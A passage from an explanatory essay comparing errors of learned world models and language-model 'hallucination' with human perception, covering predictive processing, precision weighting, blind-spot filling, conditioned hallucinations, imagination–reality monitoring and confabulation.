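where ẑ is the predicted encoded frame. A frame unlike anything the simulator has learned to draw tends to change a lot. The other signs are how much a prediction shifts during the last denoising steps, and how much predictions from different random noise disagree. All three are higher in fast-moving scenes, so the researchers divide them by the amount of motion. On 9,000 new sequences, each sign had a correlation of about −0.8 with the quality of the simulator's predictions.

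This shows that the warning signs predict errors. The evidence that sparse data cause the errors comes partly from maps of four tasks, where the warning signs were strongest near the edge of the states the data covered. Changing the data is a better test of whether sparse data cause the errors.

The original data were very uneven, with 26% of frames coming from just 20 tasks. Hansen and Wang trained the simulator further while drawing equally from every task. On new sequences from the same 200 tasks, its predictions improved by 0.88 decibels, or roughly 18% less squared error. The clearest effect was that the simulator ignored actions less, as measured by the ratio of its error with shuffled actions to its error with the correct ones. This ratio rose by 0.27 when the part that predicts frames trained on the balanced data, but by only 0.02 when it trained for as long on the original mix.

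Balancing old data did not help with ten new tasks, so 50 new recordings were collected for each. In one version, the simulator tried out possible actions, and the program carried out those with the strongest warning signs to record what really happened. The table compares sources of new data. The middle column compares predictions with simply repeating the last frame, and the last column gives the score of a program that used the simulator to plan.

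| New data | Prediction quality (decibels) | Planning score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen by warning signs | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert play | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All sources | +4.0 | 0.390 |

Using the warning signs achieved about 90% of the planning score obtained with expert or human play. Recordings of random actions greatly improved the predicted pictures but not planning, perhaps because random play seldom reaches the situations that matter for success. The scores come from only three attempts per task, so small differences may be noise. Hansen and Wang acknowledge that the results may not carry over to much larger simulators or real robots.

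### Whether the tests are too strict

A good record of predictions shows that a model can distinguish the situations that mattered for those predictions. It does not show which of several possible internal models the system uses, or whether that internal model will work under new conditions.

Defenders of these models can reply that the tests require more than the training data or the user did. They can argue that Kepler had an accurate model of orbits without a theory of force, and so does a network that fits ellipses. Faulting the network for not learning Newton's law would then treat one useful description of the world as the only acceptable one. They might add that a planet's path reveals almost nothing about the planet's mass, so the network could not have learned the mass that Newton's formula requires.

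Vafa and colleagues had largely anticipated the point about mass. In one test they rescaled the forces so that the planet's mass made no difference, and the predictions were still poor. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, which affect each other's paths, and again did not recover Newton's law. The more general reply is still reasonable, since their test can only show that a network lacks the particular world model the researchers chose to look for.

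The paper's own Othello results also suggest that the test misses something. Training one network on games did not improve its scores for treating identical boards alike and different boards differently, but it raised the network's accuracy from 75% to 96% when it learned to judge which colour had more discs. The paper presents a correlation between its scores and this kind of learning as support for the test, but does not report whether the correlation is positive or negative. The published tables imply that it is negative, mainly because of one untrained network with extreme values, so it does not support the test.

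The compression test for taxi routes fails a pair of routes if the model rejects even one turn across 30 sampled continuations. If those continuations average 50 turns, a model that wrongly rejected one turn in 2,000 at random would fail about half the pairs. The model trained on random routes scored 50%, so very rare mistakes could explain its score.

The reconstructed map is better evidence of a deeper problem. When Vafa and colleagues added random mistakes to correct routes at the model's own error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan than the model's map was, so the model's mistakes were not just random. Still, this model completed 93% of its journeys when detours replaced half of its turns, while the one trained on shortest routes completed none. A company choosing between them would learn more from testing both with closed roads than from comparing their maps.

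## How learned models compare with human perception

Some neuroscientists and philosophers describe human perception in terms that also fit a generative model. On their view, called predictive processing, the brain has learned a model of the world and uses it to generate what a person sees and hears, while sensory input corrects the result. Proponents often call perception a "controlled hallucination". If they are right, people and language models both produce plausible guesses, and the main question is what corrects those guesses.

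### From unconscious inference to prediction error

In the nineteenth century, the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that perception involves unconscious inference. The light that reaches the eye could have come from many scenes, so the brain uses past experience to work out the most likely one. The psychologist Richard Gregory later illustrated the idea with a hollow mask. When lit from behind, the inside of the mask looks like an ordinary face with its nose pointing outwards, because people have very strong expectations about faces. The philosopher Evan Thompson, in *Reality is not a controlled hallucination*, lists the AI researcher Max Clowes and the psychologist Chris Frith among those who then proposed versions of the controlled-hallucination idea. The philosopher Andy Clark and the neuroscientist Anil Seth have since made it widely known, Seth especially through his 2021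 book *Being You*.

*Perception As Controlled Hallucination* (Clark, 2019) describes two demonstrations of how expectation affects hearing. In the first, a spoken sentence is reduced to a few pure tones. Most people initially hear only beeps and whistles, but after hearing the original sentence, they hear its words in the same tones. In the second, experimenters told people that a recording might contain a faint trace of Bing Crosby singing "White Christmas". A substantial number heard the song, although the recording was only white noise. Expectation can therefore make people hear something that isn't there, as well as help them make out real speech.

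Predictive processing explains both results in the same way. Higher levels of the brain send predictions to lower levels, which send back the prediction error, the difference between the prediction and the incoming signal. The brain then revises its prediction to reduce the error. Big Questions Online's *Is Perception a 'Controlled Hallucination'?* reports that Seth cited a study in which signals travelled in opposite directions across the visual cortex on different frequency bands, as one would expect if predictions flow down and errors flow up.

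How far an error changes the prediction depends on precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, so a signal that varies little has high precision. If the uncertainty follows bell curves, the best estimate of a single quantity is

estimate = prior + w · (reading − prior), where w = π_reading / (π_prior + π_reading)

The prior is the value expected in advance, the reading is the value from the senses, and each π is a precision. Suppose someone expects an object to be 10 metres away, with a precision of 1, and their visual reading is 20 metres.

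| Precision of the reading | Weight w | Estimate from a reading of 20 | Estimate from a reading of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (good light) | 0.8 | 18 | 26 |
| 0.25 (fog) | 0.2 | 12 | 14 |
| 0 (no input counts) | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In the first row, the estimate follows the scene closely. In the last row, the person would see the object at 10 metres wherever it actually was, which is a hallucination in the ordinary sense. The weight w therefore measures how strongly sensory data determine the estimate. *Cross-modal auditory priors drive the perception of bistable visual stimuli* describes robust behavioural evidence that people rely more on their expectations when sensory data are less informative.

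Expectations can also make perception more accurate. Precisions add, so the estimate in good light has a precision of 5, compared with 4 for the reading alone. If the person's expectations are realistic, the estimate will be closer to the truth, on average, than the reading.

The balance can go wrong if the prior gets too much weight or the reading gets too little. If the prior's precision rises from 1 to 16 while the reading's stays at 4, w falls to 0.2 and the estimate is 12, the same as in fog. *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* applies this to people who hear voices. They may have too much confidence in the expectation of a voice, or they may give too little weight to the silence that contradicts it. In the example, both faults give the same estimate, but confidence in it is higher with the strong prior, where its precision is 20, than in the fog, where its precision is only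 1.25.

### Seeing and hearing what is not there

Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves and there are no light receptors. People rarely notice it because the brain fills the gap to match its surroundings. Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues (2017), in *Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones*, tested whether people trust the filled-in part less. Participants wore 3D glasses that showed each image to only one eye. They looked at a point between two striped discs and had to choose the disc with unbroken stripes. Some discs had a small patch in the middle with stripes running the other way. When the patch was in plain view, participants in the first experiment chose correctly 98.8% of the time. When it fell inside the blind spot, they saw unbroken stripes.

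In the most important trials, both discs looked unbroken but one covered the blind spot. Only that disc could be hiding a patch, so the sensible choice was the other one. Across four experiments, however, participants were about 14% more likely to choose the disc in the blind spot. They also preferred discs elsewhere on the same side of the visual field, but much more weakly. In a fifth experiment they had to choose the disc with the patch, and the bias reversed. This suggests they took the filled-in disc to be a better example of unbroken stripes, rather than simply preferring its position.

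Predictive processing offers an explanation for the preference for filled-in content. The blind spot sends no signal, so nothing contradicts the prediction there, and the filled-in stripes may seem less noisy than real ones. Ehinger and colleagues call this explanation vague and speculative. People also don't always prefer filled-in content. *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects* reports three experiments in which people were most confident about shapes they could see in full. In hearing, people may not notice the filling-in. In *Confidence in auditory perceptual completion*, listeners heard interrupted tones as continuous when noise covered the gaps, and their confidence did not reveal which tones were really continuous, even though the experimenters had played them examples beforehand.

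Expectation can also make people hear a whole sound that wasn't played. Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017), in *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, repeatedly showed people a checkerboard while playing a tone that they could only just hear. Over 12 blocks of 30 trials, the tone was fainter or absent more and more often, while the checkerboard kept appearing. Participants pressed a button to report whether they had heard the tone, and held it down longer the more confident they were.

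The 59 participants were in four groups: 15 with a psychotic illness who heard voices, 14 with a similar illness who did not, 15 who heard voices every day but had no diagnosis, and 15 with neither. All four groups reported tones that the experimenters had not played. The people who heard voices did so more often and with more confidence, whether or not they had a diagnosis. When the tone was easier to hear, they did not report more tones than the others, so they were not simply more willing to answer "yes".

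In brain scans, areas that respond to tones were more active when participants reported a tone that wasn't there than when they correctly reported silence, which suggests that they really heard something. Powers and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to the responses, in which a number ν represents how heavily a person weighs expectation relative to evidence. This number is similar to the prior's precision divided by the reading's, a ratio that would be 0.25 in good light and 4 in fog. People who heard voices had higher values of ν. People with psychosis were slower to recognize that the checkerboard had stopped predicting the tone.

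Later studies of the same kind have mostly found that hallucinations are associated with strong expectations, but it is less clear which expectations matter. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* mentions work suggesting that people prone to hallucinations have a general expectation of hearing speech in noise and are no more sensitive than others to expectations created in the laboratory.

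### Telling imagined images from seen ones

Imagining an apple activates much of the same brain machinery as seeing one, so the brain needs a way to tell the two apart. In *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) argue that this need arises from what imagination is for. Someone who imagines turning a couch to see whether it will fit through a door needs the same knowledge of how objects look and move that they use in seeing. A complete second copy of that knowledge would be wasteful, and copying only the image would not work because an image alone can't show what happens next. The brain therefore reuses its perceptual system, at the risk of mistaking an imagined couch for a real one.

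In 1910, Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects there. All of them thought they were imagining the pictures. Later experiments were harder to interpret, because participants who do many trials soon realise that real images may appear and start looking for them.

Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, avoided this by testing each of about 270 people only once. Participants looked at flickering noise on a screen and imagined a pattern of stripes. On the last trial, real stripes gradually appeared in the noise until they were barely detectable. These stripes ran in the imagined direction for some people and at right angles to it for others. The researchers then asked whether the stripes had been real or imagined.

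The experiment tested three hypotheses. If the brain keeps imagined and real signals separate, it should make no difference whether the real stripes run in the same direction as the imagined ones. If it treats any signal that matches the imagined image as imagination, as Perky's result suggests, people should be less likely to call matching stripes real. If it adds the two signals together and calls the total real when it passes a threshold, they should be more likely to do so. The results fitted the third hypothesis, with 41% of people judging matching stripes to be real, compared with 25% for stripes at right angles. Suppose that imagining contributes a strength of 3, the real stripes contribute 4 and the threshold is 6. Matching stripes reach 7 and seem real, while stripes at right angles stay at 4 because the imagined signal doesn't add to theirs.

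Another 339 people did the same task without any real stripes on the last trial. Those who said the stripes were real had imagined them more vividly, with an average rating of 2.8 compared with 2.3 for the rest.

Confidence does little to help people notice when they have mistaken imagination for reality. In *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) found that when imagining a pattern made people more likely to report seeing it, their confidence shifted too. At the end of the experiment, participants showed some awareness of the overall effect, but this awareness was not associated with better insight on individual trials.

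In 2025 the same laboratory looked for the combined signal in the brain. Volunteers in a scanner imagined stripes sloping one way while watching a screen that showed faint stripes on half the trials (Scientific American, *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*). They reported seeing stripes more often when the stripes they imagined matched the ones they were looking for, even if the screen showed none. *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, von Rein, Kok and colleagues, 2025) reports that activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain that helps people recognise objects, predicted these confusions from trial to trial. Another region, the anterior insula, seemed to turn the graded signal into a yes-or-no judgement.

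Scans like these show a correlation. To show that the signal causes the judgement, researchers would have to stimulate the fusiform gyrus and see whether images start to seem more or less real, which Dijkstra's team plans to do. Signal strength is also unlikely to be the only cue, since someone who vividly imagines a pink elephant still won't believe it is real. In May 2026, Fleming and Dijkstra wrote in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery* that it was still unknown how the brain tells imagination from perception.

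### Whether perception deserves the word

Raymond Tallis, in *Perception as a Controlled Hallucination*, accepts that people make perceptual mistakes but objects to calling perception a hallucination. When someone sees a cup that is really there, a hallucination so tightly controlled by reality "seems indistinguishable from veridical perception". Tallis adds that people can identify illusions only because most of their other perceptions are accurate. Scientists also rely on perception when they study the brain, so if perception were a fantasy, they could not find that out.

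Thompson makes a similar charge of circularity and also sees a category error. Thompson argues that perception is something a whole animal does in relation to its surroundings, so placing it inside the brain is like placing flight inside a bird's wings. Thompson objects to equating a person's experience with the content of predictive models, not to using such models to describe what the brain contributes.

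The charge of circularity is strong against the claim that experience is nothing but fantasy. It is weaker against the claim that perception is controlled hallucination, because an estimate can be constructed and still depend on the world, as the 18 metres in the first row of the table does. But anyone who gives this reply has to accept Tallis's first point. If perception is reliable because the senses control it, then "controlled" is the important part of the phrase, and "hallucination" no longer distinguishes seeing a cup from seeing one that isn't there.

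Clark partly agrees. In talks in 2017, Clark resisted adopting the term in full, arguing that perception opens people up to the world rather than cutting them off from it. In 2019, Clark suggested reversing the slogan to call hallucination "a kind of uncontrolled perception". This version keeps the claim that perception and hallucination come from the same mechanism, but it restores the contrast between them by counting only experiences that the senses do not control as hallucinations.

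The view that all of a language model's output is hallucination faces the same objection as the slogan. It can be fixed in the same way, by reserving "hallucination" for output that no relevant evidence controls, such as a guess at a stranger's birthday.

### People and models, point by point

People and models are most alike in how they learn. Clark notes that a system can learn the grammar of a language by repeatedly trying to predict the next word, and argues that the brain learns about tables and cats by predicting its sensory input. A language model also learns by prediction during pretraining, but it corrects its predictions against text that people wrote, while the brain corrects its predictions against light and sound from the objects themselves.

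People also keep correcting their perceptions from moment to moment. A language model that answers from memory has the user's prompt as evidence, but it receives nothing new while it writes except its own words, so early mistakes can lead to later ones, as Barros points out in *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate* (2025). Suppose the person who expected an object at 10 metres closed their eyes and treated their own estimate as a new reading with a precision of 4. The error would be zero, and after four rounds the estimate would still be 10 metres, but its precision would have risen from 1 to 17 without any new information about the object. A long answer that keeps building on the model's first guess has a similar fault, although the model does not literally do this calculation.

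People and other animals can also act to get better evidence. Thompson borrows an example from the philosopher Alva Noë, in which someone looking for a flashlight during a power cut stubs a toe on the furniture and revises their mental map of the room. Clark's examples include a chicken bobbing its head to judge depth and a person switching on the light. Clark complained in 2019 that discussions of AI assumed rather passive systems with no bodies or surroundings. That assumption is less accurate now that AI agents open files, run programs and read the results. Hansen and Wang's simulator did something somewhat similar to Clark's examples when it chose actions by how unreliable its predictions of their results seemed.

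It is harder to compare how well people and models distinguish their own inventions from evidence. People seem to rely partly on how strong a signal is, and vivid imagery can mislead them. A chatbot has an advantage because markers in its input show which words came from the user and which it wrote itself. But the markers don't show whether a statement the chatbot wrote is accurate recall or invention. Some networks have internal patterns that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and these are the closest thing to a reality signal that researchers have found. They can fail too, as they did with Karpathy's name, because they register whether a name is familiar, not whether the model has learned the fact the user wants.

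Some researchers have compared the brain's ability to check itself to a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces imitations of the training data and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real examples. Gershman (2019), in *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, proposes that the brain contains a similar pair and learns partly by telling reality from imagination. Zareh, Manshaei and Zahabi (2021), in *Modeling the Hallucinating Brain*, assign the generator's role to visual areas and the discriminator's to parts of the frontal cortex, and suggest that visual hallucinations occur when the discriminator fails. They have not tested this model and call it a first step. Engineers usually keep only the generator after training, whereas a person still needs the discriminator.

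Finally, people suffer the consequences of their mistakes. Someone who misjudges a step falls, and Seth connects perception with the body's need to stay alive. The consequences also affect which errors people make. Mistaking a rustling branch for a predator wastes a little energy, while the opposite mistake may be fatal, so frequent false alarms can be sensible. When a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a drug, the error harms the patient, and the model changes only if its developers use the error in later training. Kalai and colleagues observe that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty from life outside school, whereas developers mostly evaluate language models with exams that penalize doing so.

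### What retrieval, tools and cameras add

Developers can give a model evidence while it works, and each way of doing so supplies a different part of what the senses provide.

Retrieved documents act like a sensory reading that the model combines with its prior. But they are somebody's description of the world, so they can be wrong or out of date. A model that gives them too little weight repeats what it learned in training, and one that gives them too much repeats their mistakes, as GPT-5.5 sometimes did with a faulty chess record.

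Tools can provide something closer to a prediction error. When an agent runs a program that it expected to work and gets an error message, the message depends on what happened on the computer, regardless of what anyone has written about the program. The agent can then change the program and try again. This works well in software and mathematics, where a computer can test a result in seconds. No such tool can settle some other questions, such as what a medieval king was thinking.

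Camera images are the model input closest to what human senses provide, but a model can still give them too little weight. Luthra (2026), in *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, notes that the resulting hallucinations often arise when expectations learned from language overpower what is in the picture, and cites a 2024 study by Favero and colleagues in which giving the image more influence reduced them. According to predictive processing, the same imbalance causes human hallucinations, and the remedy amounts to raising w. A single photograph also shows a scene from only one viewpoint. A person who is unsure what is behind a chair can walk round it, but a model needs a camera it can move, or at least a user willing to take another picture.

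None of this evidence normally changes the trained network. An agent can use what it learns from an error message only while the message remains in the text it is working from or in notes it can read later. A person who stubs a toe on furniture in the dark will usually remember where the furniture is the next night, without needing notes.

With suitable equipment, a model can have its errors corrected during use about as well as a person can on some narrow tasks, and it may be better at checking a long calculation. But for most questions about people, places and events, it still gets its evidence through text.

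### Confabulation as a closer parallel

A chatbot produces statements rather than experiences, so perception may be the wrong human ability to compare it with. Confabulation is a better match. For example, a patient with a memory disorder who has been in hospital for weeks may sincerely describe taking a business trip the day before.

People with normal memories also confabulate, especially about the reasons for what they do. In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but explained their choice by qualities such as the knit, and nobody mentioned position. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a patient whose brain hemispheres surgeons had disconnected. They showed a chicken's foot to the left hemisphere, which controls speech, and a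 snowy scene to the right. The patient's left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, chose a picture of a shovel. Asked why, the patient said a shovel was needed to clean out the chicken shed. The left hemisphere had not seen the snow, so the patient gave a reason that fitted the chicken's foot.

Claude's mistaken claim that it carried the one when adding is very similar. In both cases the explanation is fluent and plausible but comes from general knowledge of how such things usually happen rather than access to the real cause.

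The comparison with human perception fits invented citations less well. Patients who confabulate usually do so about their own lives and after brain damage, whereas a language model invents facts about any subject and does so while working as designed. Most healthy people asked for a stranger's birthday notice that they don't know it.

### A shared principle or a misleading likeness

Barros concludes from a review of 75 articles on people and machines that hallucination is inherent in any intelligence that predicts from incomplete data, and that a system that never hallucinated would never infer or imagine anything. This conclusion doesn't distinguish making a guess from presenting it as fact. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain is inferring from incomplete data without hallucinating.

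Luthra also sees hallucination as a by-product of prediction, and attributes the difference between brains and models to feedback. In Luthra's account, the brain checks what it generates against its senses, while most AI models have no built-in way to do so. Luthra proposes a system of specialised modules that would check one another's hypotheses. The argument is plausible, but the accompanying experiment tested whether a language model's internal features became more stable, not whether feedback reduces hallucination.

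Kalai and colleagues, by contrast, call the errors of language models fundamentally different from human perceptual experience, and Rathkopf also regards the likeness as misleading. Šekrst's reason is that human hallucinations involve perception and experience, whereas a model's errors do not, so far, correspond to any mental state. This is a reason not to infer anything about a model's experience from the word "hallucination", but it isn't an objection to comparing how people and models weigh expectations and evidence, because that comparison is about mechanism.

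The comparison fits some systems better than others. Baker and Kanade's program for enlarging faces matches the idea of controlled hallucination almost exactly, with its stock of other faces as the prior and the blurred original as the reading. A chatbot summarising a document also has a prior and a reading, but nothing in its design forces the summary to agree with the document. When a chatbot answers from memory, only the question constrains it. If the question is about a stranger's birthday, the answer doesn't depend on the true date, as in the last row of the table.
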